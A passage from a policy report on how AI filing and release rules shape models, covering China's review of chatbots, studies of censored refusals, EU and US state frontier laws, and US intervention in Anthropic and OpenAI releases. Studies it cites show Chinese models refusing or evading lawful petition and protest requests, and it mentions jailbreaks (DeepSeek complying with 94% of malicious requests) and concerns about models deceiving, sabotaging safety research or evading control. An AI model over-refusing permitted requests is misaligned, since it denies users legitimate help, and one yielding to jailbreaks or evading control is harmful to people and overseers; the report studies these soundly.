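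Review can still change products. Repeated retuning probably does so more effectively than outright rejection, after which a company might give up.

The official record also shows little about how a service changes after it is listed. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the details of only one existing filing, although more than 1,100 services were already on its list. Developers update their models much more often than that. Under the national standard, a company should repeat its own safety assessment after an "important" update, but the company largely decides which updates are important. A model that officials tested thoroughly could therefore change considerably within months without the public list showing it.

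### Apple's long wait

Apple has had the most visible delay. It released Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones and computers, in the United States and other countries in autumn 2024, but Chinese users didn't get a trial version until 4 November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*.

Yicai's *国行苹果AI功能完成备案，合作方包括阿里* (2026) reports that Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its generative AI filing on 8 July and that Alibaba was among its partners. 张 (2026), in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, reproduces the CAC's announcement of 15 July, which named Apple's service as one of seven services that run on the phone itself.

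Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, said in October that the Apple Intelligence features had approval for the Chinese market. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the first batch would include live translation, writing tools and image cleanup, but not the new AI version of Siri. The full launch is due in December, according to China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026). In early November, Apple's filing also gained two uses, on tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

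Some of the two-year delay had a cause other than the review. Outside China, Apple strengthens its features with models from Google and OpenAI, but those models are not available in China. Apple would have had to find a Chinese partner and rebuild part of the product around Alibaba's Qwen however long the filing took.

Apple's filing number may give a better idea of how long the review took. It contains the digits 20250616, which look like the date 16 June 2025. If the Shanghai office received the application that day, the process took nearly 13 months. But the meaning of the digits is unconfirmed, and they might mark some other step.

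It is also not known what Apple did during that time. The CAC may have sent the model back for retuning, or the filing may have sat in a queue. Officials may also have been working out how to treat models that run on a phone, where a company can't correct a bad answer just by changing its own servers. The 2025 standard introduced rules for such models, including a keyword check on the device and updates whenever the device goes online, and the CAC then announced seven phone services together. That timing suggests, but does not establish, that the delay had more to do with the new category than with the model's answers.

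Apple's case helps show when a service needs a full filing rather than registration. Alibaba's Qwen has a filing number that seems to date from September 2023. If building on a filed model were enough to qualify for registration, Apple could have registered with the local office. Instead it completed a full filing for its service, presumably because some features run on Apple's own model.

The filing number also appeared in the records of another regulator, the industry ministry. When Apple renewed the network licence for its first folding phone, the iPhone Duo, in September, the ministry's updated documents listed numbers for three models, including Apple's and Qwen. Apple could sell iPhones in China throughout, but it had to wait for permission to switch on the AI. The wait still hurt Apple because its Chinese rivals already offered such features.

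Apple's Chinese customers will get a different product from Americans, with a Chinese partner's model and, for now, fewer features. The filing's clearest effect was on the release date, and it is uncertain how much it contributed to these differences. Apple is using a Chinese partner because Google and OpenAI are absent from the market, and it has not said why the new Siri is missing.

### Finding the services that never filed

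China requires chatbots open to the public to display a filing number, which makes enforcement easier than in New York, where an employer without a posted audit may have done nothing wrong. If a chatbot shows no number, an official or a competitor has reason to ask why, and anyone can check a displayed number against the published lists. Enforcement is harder for small apps because there are so many of them, and a single developer can build one in an afternoon.

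In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first targets included services offered to the public without a filing or registration. By June it had reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including mini-programs, which are small apps that run inside a larger one. That is about three times the 1,183 services that had completed a filing or registration by the end of 2025.

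The comparison suggests that many small products had been operating outside the system, but the 3,500 figure is not a count of missing filings. The campaign also covered products such as apps that generate fake nude pictures, which would be illegal even with a filing. The CAC did not say how many of the products later returned with a filing or registration number. If a large share did, the campaign may account for part of the rise in local registrations from the second half of 2025 onward.

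Officials also check services after they have been filed. The Carnegie Endowment describes specialised CAC teams that audited companies' compliance, focusing strongly on whether models gave appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. Such audits could partly make up for testing a model only once. They would catch an update that made a model's political answers worse, but perhaps not one that made its medical advice worse.

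New rules in 2026 also cover services that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. Testing the underlying model is least informative for this kind of product, because the harm may come from months of conversation with one lonely person. The Cyberspace Administration of China now mentions these services separately in its notices. In September and October it accepted one such service but did not say how many had applied.

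## Do Chinese models behave differently because of the filing rule?

Chinese officials who review generative AI concentrate on political content, so if their review changes products, the change should appear in how models answer political questions. Chinese models do handle these questions differently from models built elsewhere, often by a wide margin. It is much harder to show that the filing rule causes this difference, because companies that file must also obey China's censorship laws, and they train their models partly on text that those laws have already shaped.

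### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese, and the other five were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. Each model answered every question in 100 separate conversations, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, which allowed fewer.

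| Model, asked in Chinese | Tested | Refusal rate | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | About 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | About 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as "completely inaccurate" if it left out the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her profession and her arrest.

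The gap in accuracy is less consistent than the gap in refusals. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were wrong about as often as the GPT models. But BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and its inaccuracy rate was only 8%, so refusals evidently do not count as inaccurate. If that 8% is a share of all responses, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely wrong.

Some of the errors look like evasion. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Another discussed internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a model may also invent a biography because it knows too little, so refusals are better evidence of deliberate restriction.

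### Could something else explain the gap?

Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive topics, which China allows people to discuss or on which the official position is well known, such as Xi Jinping, the charity law and the 1911 Revolution. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and the gap with the foreign models shrank. If the gap were due to the Chinese models being less capable or their makers having different priorities, they should also do badly on uncontroversial questions. In their supplement, they report that BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom on leaders and policies.

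That rules out a general lack of ability as the main cause, but not gaps in training data. After decades of censorship, Chinese text contains little about protests, so a model's training data might include a lot about Deng Xiaoping and almost nothing about a riot in 2011. Pan and Xu therefore asked the questions in English as well. The models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if gaps in Chinese text were part of the cause. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.

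A comparison using ChatGLM comes closest to testing the rule itself, because Pan and Xu tested a version released before the generative AI rules took effect on 15 August 2023. That version refused 10% of the questions, while the other three Chinese models refused about 43% on average. The foreign models' refusal rates hardly changed over the same period. Subtracting the foreign change from the Chinese one gives an apparent effect of about 33 percentage points.

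That estimate depends on a single "before" model from one developer. Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness, and later evidence gives this some support. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined GLM-4-9B, a later model from Zhipu, the company behind ChatGLM. Human reviewers judged 88% of its answers to sensitive questions in Chinese accurate, and it refused 12%. Although the questions were different, this model from after the rules seems about as open as ChatGLM was before them. Another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, often took the Communist Party's line in Chinese, so the developer alone does not explain how open a model is.

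Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the gap. The models they compared differ in many ways besides the laws they fall under, and the study observed each model at roughly one point in time. Pan and Xu cannot rule out that training data and engineering choices account for part of the gap.

### What could filing add to censorship law?

The 2023 rules introduced a content duty as well as the filing requirement, so even proof that regulation caused the refusals would not show that filing did. Before those rules, Chinese internet companies already had to police content on their platforms, and the CAC could fine them or shut them down.

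Filing does change when a company has to deal with bad answers. Under a content law alone, a company can launch, wait for complaints and patch the model. If it has to satisfy officials first, bad answers delay the launch. Filing also gives engineers numerical targets. These probably do not explain Pan and Xu's results for the three models tested in 2023, because the standards committee did not publish its pass marks until 2024.

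Lawyers' descriptions of repeated retuning during review are still the best evidence that filing has an effect of its own. Filing probably makes companies apply the censorship rules earlier and more thoroughly than they would without it, but nobody has measured by how much.

In principle, a better test could compare public generative AI services that must file with those that don't have to, ideally from the same company. The content duty applies to both groups, but the filing duty applies only to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The groups would still differ in other ways, because services that can shape opinion are also the ones people ask about politics.

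### Newer models

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They wrote 72 political requests for help with lawful, peaceful activities, such as petitions. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, for a total of 216. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

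| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models refused | Four American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities.

Moving a request to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points and the American models' by 23. The 39-point difference roughly measures what is distinctive about the Chinese models. The American increase shows that models built outside the Chinese system are also more cautious about politics in China, perhaps because organising there is riskier for the user.

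The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people (59.7%) than when it only expressed an opinion (32.6%). Even when the request supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for organising. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors left up much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. Because that pattern is older than the filing rule, the models' behaviour is at least as consistent with general censorship as with an effect of filing.

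The models were less selective than the censors in that research. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the four models to classify such requests, three nearly always recognised that no organising was involved. The developers may have chosen broad restrictions because officials punish a forbidden answer more severely than an unnecessary refusal, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

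On a separate set of harmful requests, Liu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups of models. The Chinese models' extra caution on political requests, compared with other harmful ones, was 18.4 points, but reshuffling which models counted as Chinese produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.243). The gap disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

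*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) used older models but covered more countries. It analysed 156,486 descriptions of 2,371 political figures, written by 14 models in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. But the two Russian models refused most often about Russians, and Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. China's filing rule does not explain the refusals by the Russian models or Gemini, so companies evidently restrict answers about politics at home for other reasons too.

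Baidu's model seldom refused in that study, even about Chinese figures. It more often left out facts that at least 80% of the models had mentioned. Noels and colleagues treat such omissions as a softer form of censorship, but the evidence for China is thin. Only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any accusation of a crime that enough models agreed on. Baidu's model also gave shorter answers in general, which could explain some of the omissions.

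In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English. The six Chinese models scored between 0 and 6 out of 10, with Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scoring zero in both languages. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, so the scores measure agreement with Taiwan's official position as well as freedom from Chinese censorship. Mistral Large 3, a French model, scored 4 in Chinese and 3 in English, lower than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which scored 5 and 6.

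Several Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and Ko suggests that their developers may have deliberately tuned them to promote Beijing's position to English speakers. The clearest case is DeepSeek Chat, which passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and passed none in English that it failed in Chinese. Ko's test gives p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. An exact test, which is more reliable with so few questions, gives p = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

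Other tests suggest the opposite. NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Frank found that GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused some of the same topics in Chinese. Developers might well produce this pattern if they expect officials to test their models in Chinese, but training on censored Chinese-language websites might also produce it.

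Chinese models also differ greatly in how often they restrict questions about China. Frank screened 46 models by pairing questions about China with similar ones about other countries, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Baidu's ERNIE and the small model Qwen3-8B each restricted the Chinese questions 74 percentage points more often than the paired ones. The gap was 9 points for Kimi K2 and zero for MiniMax. The models would probably vary less if review held them all to the same political standard.

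However, Frank and Ko both accessed the models through OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to various hosts. Pan and Xu also used developer connections instead of the consumer apps, but they found further restrictions when they tested the chatbots manually. Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes told the user to change the subject and then deleted the conversation. These studies may therefore understate the restrictions in the services that officials review, which are those offered to the public in China.

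### In the model or around it?

A company can restrict a chatbot by training the model differently, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks certain questions or replaces certain answers. A filter changes only the service, and the company can switch it off for other customers. If the restriction is in the weights, the company has built a different model, and every copy of that model has the restriction.

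Researchers can most easily distinguish a model's own restrictions from those imposed by a company's filter when the company publishes the weights, because they can then run the model on their own computers without the filter. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran DeepSeek R1 this way and found that it still restricted its answers. They collected about 10,030 questions that R1 restricted but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases, and openly refused in 2.7%. They chose the questions because R1 restricted them, so the total does not measure how often R1 restricts answers in ordinary use.

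Frank's results suggest that R1 was not the first model with such restrictions built in, although Naseh and colleagues believed it was. Qwen2.5-7B, released four months before R1, gave answers with party framing to 94% of sensitive questions in Chinese. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also identifies an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both R1 and Qwen3.

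Restrictions in a model's weights aren't necessarily deliberate, because the model can also pick up the government's views from its training text. Frank tested this by suppressing the part of each model's internal activity associated with politically sensitive topics. Two of three Chinese models then answered accurately. Their weights already contained the facts, which suggests that later training had stopped the models from stating them. The third, Qwen3-8B, often substituted the wrong historical event, so its factual knowledge may have been harder to separate from the restriction.

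The restrictions are also partly reversible. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that independent groups have changed R1's political behaviour without retraining it from scratch, and describes its censorship as neither a removable surface layer nor a permanent trait.

Filters also block some questions. In Ko's test, Qwen3 Max returned error messages for several questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?", which suggests that a server-side filter blocked them. Noels and colleagues likewise attribute error messages and identical, repeated refusals to filters, and individually worded refusals to training. By that measure, DeepSeek used both filters and training in 2024. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of filters and training in their own results.

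China's national standard tests a model's output before any filter is applied, which gives companies a reason to change the weights. But the behavior of published models doesn't clearly match the standard. Frank gave four Qwen models the same 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, refused one, and Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers got the highest score on Frank's five-point scale for following the party's line. An AI model assigned those scores, and in a related task it reported evasion about three times as often as a human reviewer did, so the trend is only suggestive.

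The standard's limit on unnecessary refusals might explain the fall, but a model that answers everything would fail on the separate list of questions it must refuse. Perhaps these 16 questions would not be on that list, or perhaps officials accept a party-line answer in place of a refusal. Alibaba may also never have submitted these small versions for review. Whatever the reason, the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of what the rule has changed.

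Liu and colleagues had the same problem. When they repeated their requests in Chinese, 23% of the political answers avoided the task without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Someone counting only refusals would have recorded these evasions as help.

### What the CAC says companies changed

Pan and Xu quote the CAC's own published account of changes at named companies. The agency says that BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web, and that the technology companies 360 and DeepInsight improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material.

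If the account is accurate, regulation changed both what went into a model and what companies filtered out afterwards. But the changes came from the 2025 enforcement campaign, not from a filing, and the agency has an incentive to present its own campaign as a success. The account omits how much data BaiChuan dropped and how its model behaved before and after. Still, it suggests that companies had substantial changes left to make almost two years after the filing rule took effect.

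### What stayed the same

The filing rule has not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier. DeepSeek judged its V4 model to be about three to six months behind the leading models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. American government evaluators tested the model in April 2026 and put the gap at about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Time spent on political tuning and review might explain some of that gap, but Chinese developers also differ from American ones in computing power, funding and expertise, and nobody has separated these causes.

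There is no sign that filing has changed the basic architecture of Chinese models either. The models Frank examined, Chinese and American, are all transformers, the standard design for language models. The rule covers a model's data and answers, so it gives companies little reason to redesign the network. The companies added their political restrictions in later training, each in its own way. When Frank transferred the internal signal for political topics from a Qwen model to a Zhipu model, it had no clear effect.

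DeepSeek trained its models to avoid politically sensitive answers, but the review seems to have done little to protect them against misuse. NIST tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, with a common jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST is a US agency, and the US is China's main rival in AI, but the gap is too large for small choices in the test to explain.

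This is to be expected from a review that focuses on political content and requires no tests for help with weapons or for a model copying itself. Chinese companies may test for these dangers voluntarily, but there is no public evidence that the filing rule has led any of them to do so.

### Did companies change what they sell?

A company can also respond to the rule by changing its customers instead of its model. Bit Wise conjectured in 2024 that firms might turn to business clients, or launch abroad while they wait, but nobody seems to have tested this since. The algorithm register is little help because business products often need no filing, so it would miss companies that moved into them for that reason.

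Evidence on overseas launches is no better. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish model weights that anyone in the world can download, but this also wins them users and attention, so it does not show they were avoiding a queue at home. Researchers could compare each product's overseas launch date with its Chinese filing date. If Chinese companies regularly launched products abroad several months before their Chinese filings, and did so more often after 2023, the conjecture would look much stronger.

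There is more evidence that companies build on models someone else has already filed. In January 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counted more than 200 filed models in the city and 147 applications that had used the lighter process of local registration. By the autumn, new local registrations across China outnumbered new filings.

The filing rule probably encourages small companies to build on filed models, since doing so lets them avoid the full review. But training a competitive model is expensive, and most small software companies would build on somebody else's under any rules. Developers in countries without a filing rule do the same. To attribute the trend to filing, researchers would need to find companies that gave up a usable model of their own to avoid the review, and no such case is public.

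## Have filing rules for frontier models changed what is released?

European and US rules for frontier models focus on dangers that China's standard hardly tests for, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Under these rules, developers are mostly asked to describe the risks themselves. The biggest known interruption to a release came in June 2026, when the US government used export controls, not a filing rule, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

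### What developers must file

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets before training starts, so the notice may arrive while the model is still in training. That is early enough to influence the design, but a notice about computing power gives officials little reason to ask for changes.

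The safety report comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that companies can follow to show compliance with the Act. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a general framework and then a report on each model. The report must explain why the company considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It is due by the time the model goes on the European market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later, so officials may receive the full report three weeks after the model's release.

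OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Commission can test any of these companies' models, restrict access to them and ask the companies for documents. If it has serious concerns about a model, it can also require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

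California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has lighter duties for small developers. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report before or at release, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also do three things:

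- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, with their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

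California officials don't have to approve these documents, and the law gives them no procedure for sending one back. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, while the European maximum would be at least 3%. The light duties were a political choice made after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

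New York's RAISE Act was originally more ambitious than California's SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the New York bill for barring companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Such a rule could keep a model off the market, whereas California's law has no test of whether a model is safe enough to release.

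Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists differences between the two laws in incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

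New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no model has yet been subject to it. New York may still become stricter than California, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California has no comparable office for its frameworks.

| Rules | What the developer provides | Who may demand a change to the model | Largest fine |
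|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice of computing power, framework, report on each model | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California: SB 53 | Framework, report at each release, regular summaries of internal risks | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek penalties | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus ownership details | Attorney general can seek penalties; a new state office can add rules | $1 million, then $3 million |
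| US: federal framework | Access to the model before release | Nobody on paper; officials have used export controls | None published |

### Old promises with new legal force

Companies were already publishing safety frameworks before these laws required them, so the laws can't be credited with those documents. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its own framework in May 2024. California's legislature described such frameworks as an existing industry practice in the findings of SB 53, but complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

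The same is true of the reports that accompany a release. Leading developers had published "system cards", which describe a model's tests and safeguards, for several years before SB 53, and a company can comply with the law by putting the required information in its system card. For a developer that already wrote long cards, the law may change little more than a few headings. Any effect is probably larger at companies that used to publish late or not at all, but nobody seems to have compared their reporting before and after January 2026.

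SB 53 changed the legal status of a developer's safety framework more than its contents. Before the law, a large developer that ignored its own safety policy risked some embarrassment, but now it can face a penalty for breaking its published framework. That could affect a product, because an engineer who wants to skip a promised safeguard has to persuade the company's lawyers.

The law could also make companies promise less. In December 2025, shortly before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This lets the company try out ambitious commitments without making each one a legal duty, but the state may be able to enforce only the more cautious document.

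A developer can also rewrite its framework. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model above a certain threshold of hacking ability, and its new model exceeds that threshold. The company could add the safeguards, delay the model or raise the threshold. If it raises the threshold, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Having to explain the change publicly may discourage a company from raising it, but the law does not prohibit doing so, and the company does not need an official to approve its explanation.

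The first known dispute under SB 53 was about what such a promise meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the model had reached the "high risk" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

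OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had already said in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI held that the model met only the first condition, while the Midas Project held that high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards and that OpenAI had failed to apply them.

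SB 53's text makes a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but not for failing to comply with the framework. A court might therefore have to decide what OpenAI's sentence means. No public enforcement action seems to have followed, and OpenAI had put the model on sale without the disputed safeguards. The law did allow the watchdog to argue that OpenAI had acted illegally, whereas before 2026 it could have accused the company only of breaking its word. Other companies may respond by writing clearer frameworks, or vaguer ones.

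The law also gives developers some control over when they have to report. They must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Chinese companies have much the same freedom to decide which updates are "important" enough for a new safety assessment. A company that releases many small updates could end up with a quite different model without publishing a new report.

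There is no well-documented case of a developer altering or withholding a frontier model because of SB 53. The law may still have an effect, since a company that must publish its test results may first fix a model that tests badly. To detect this, outsiders would need the test results from earlier versions of the model, which companies rarely publish in full.

Evidence from Europe is equally thin, partly because the Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months. Companies also send their Code of Practice reports to the Commission, and the code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce a risk. Companies have kept AI products out of Europe, but in one example, from July 2024, Meta withheld a model that handles images as well as text mainly because it worried that data protection law might not allow it to train on Europeans' posts. The duties for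 general-purpose models also did not begin until a year later.

### Review without a licence

The US federal arrangement gives better evidence about releases, because officials intervened in two launches within a month and one of the companies said what it would have done without the intervention.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. It initially gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. No rule required this. Developers had restricted releases before, most famously in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months. A limited release is therefore not in itself a sign of government influence.

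President Trump withdrew a first draft of an executive order hours before its signing in May, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security. He signed a revised order on 2 June. The order's voluntary pre-release review focuses on advanced cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Officials were to develop benchmarks to decide which models the review covers.

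Ten days later, despite the order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But Anthropic removed both models for everyone, perhaps because an online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

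*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that a jailbreak found by Amazon apparently prompted officials to act. It criticises them for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold, and after customers had begun to rely on the model. It adds that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, which makes it hard to tell whether the decision was about safety or was meant as a punishment.

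On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to the analysis firm Stratfor. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after access ended.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it limited the release at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad release.

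This evidence is unusually direct because Altman described OpenAI's original plan on the day the company departed from it. For most filing rules, researchers have to guess what a company would have done without the rule. Altman had some reason to blame the government for an unpopular restriction, but he also had strong reason not to invent a conflict with officials who could delay his product. The request almost certainly delayed general access to GPT-5.6, by roughly 12 days if OpenAI had originally planned to open it to everyone on 26 June.

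OpenAI's decision to agree is harder to explain. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is highly critical of the administration, argues that the company wanted to avoid the treatment Anthropic had received. The timing is consistent with that, since the request came within two weeks of the export controls. But OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries about cyberattacks, or wanted good relations with a large customer. According to Stratfor, the company called limited access the best way to work with the administration towards a wider release, and said it should not become "the long-term default".

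The Center for American Progress account covers who could use each model and from what date, but not whether the models themselves changed. Anthropic or OpenAI may have improved its safeguards in the meantime. If a jailbreak caused the withdrawal of Fable 5, the obvious remedy was a better filter. Nineteen days is enough time to build one, but probably too little to train and test a substantially different model. So the interventions changed release dates and who got access first, may have changed some safeguards, and probably changed little in the underlying models.

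Fable 5 also shows that a developer can change a product for safety before officials intervene. Anthropic had already split one model into two products, with stronger safeguards on the public version. A before-and-after comparison starting on 12 June would treat those safeguards as part of the original product, while one starting in April might wrongly attribute them to the June order.

A limited release may have some value even if the model stays the same. Banks, software companies and public agencies can use the first weeks to find and repair weaknesses that other users might later exploit. This benefit depends on who gets early access, and anyone who looked only for changes in the model would miss it.

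The longer-term effects depend on a framework that the administration reportedly finalised in early August and declined to release. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce a request for information about the framework. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, lists several open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

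Secrecy probably weakens the framework's influence on design. Chinese developers can train a model towards published pass marks, even if officials ask for more. An American developer can do this only if officials have told it what they will measure, and a newcomer may not learn that its model is covered until the model is nearly ready to launch. It may make sense to keep some details confidential, since a published list of hacking tests would make it easier to tune a model to pass them. But officials could withhold those details and still publish which models are covered and how long a review can last.

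### What METR found in Anthropic's report

The state laws and the European code all depend on reports that developers write about themselves. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had a rare chance to compare one such report with some of the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including models that pursue goals of their own and models that speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. For the second danger, Anthropic had set a warning threshold, which the technology site SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to accelerate it. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached this threshold, though with less confidence than before.

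METR also read a private version of the report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was slightly under two, and it suspected that even this was too high, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

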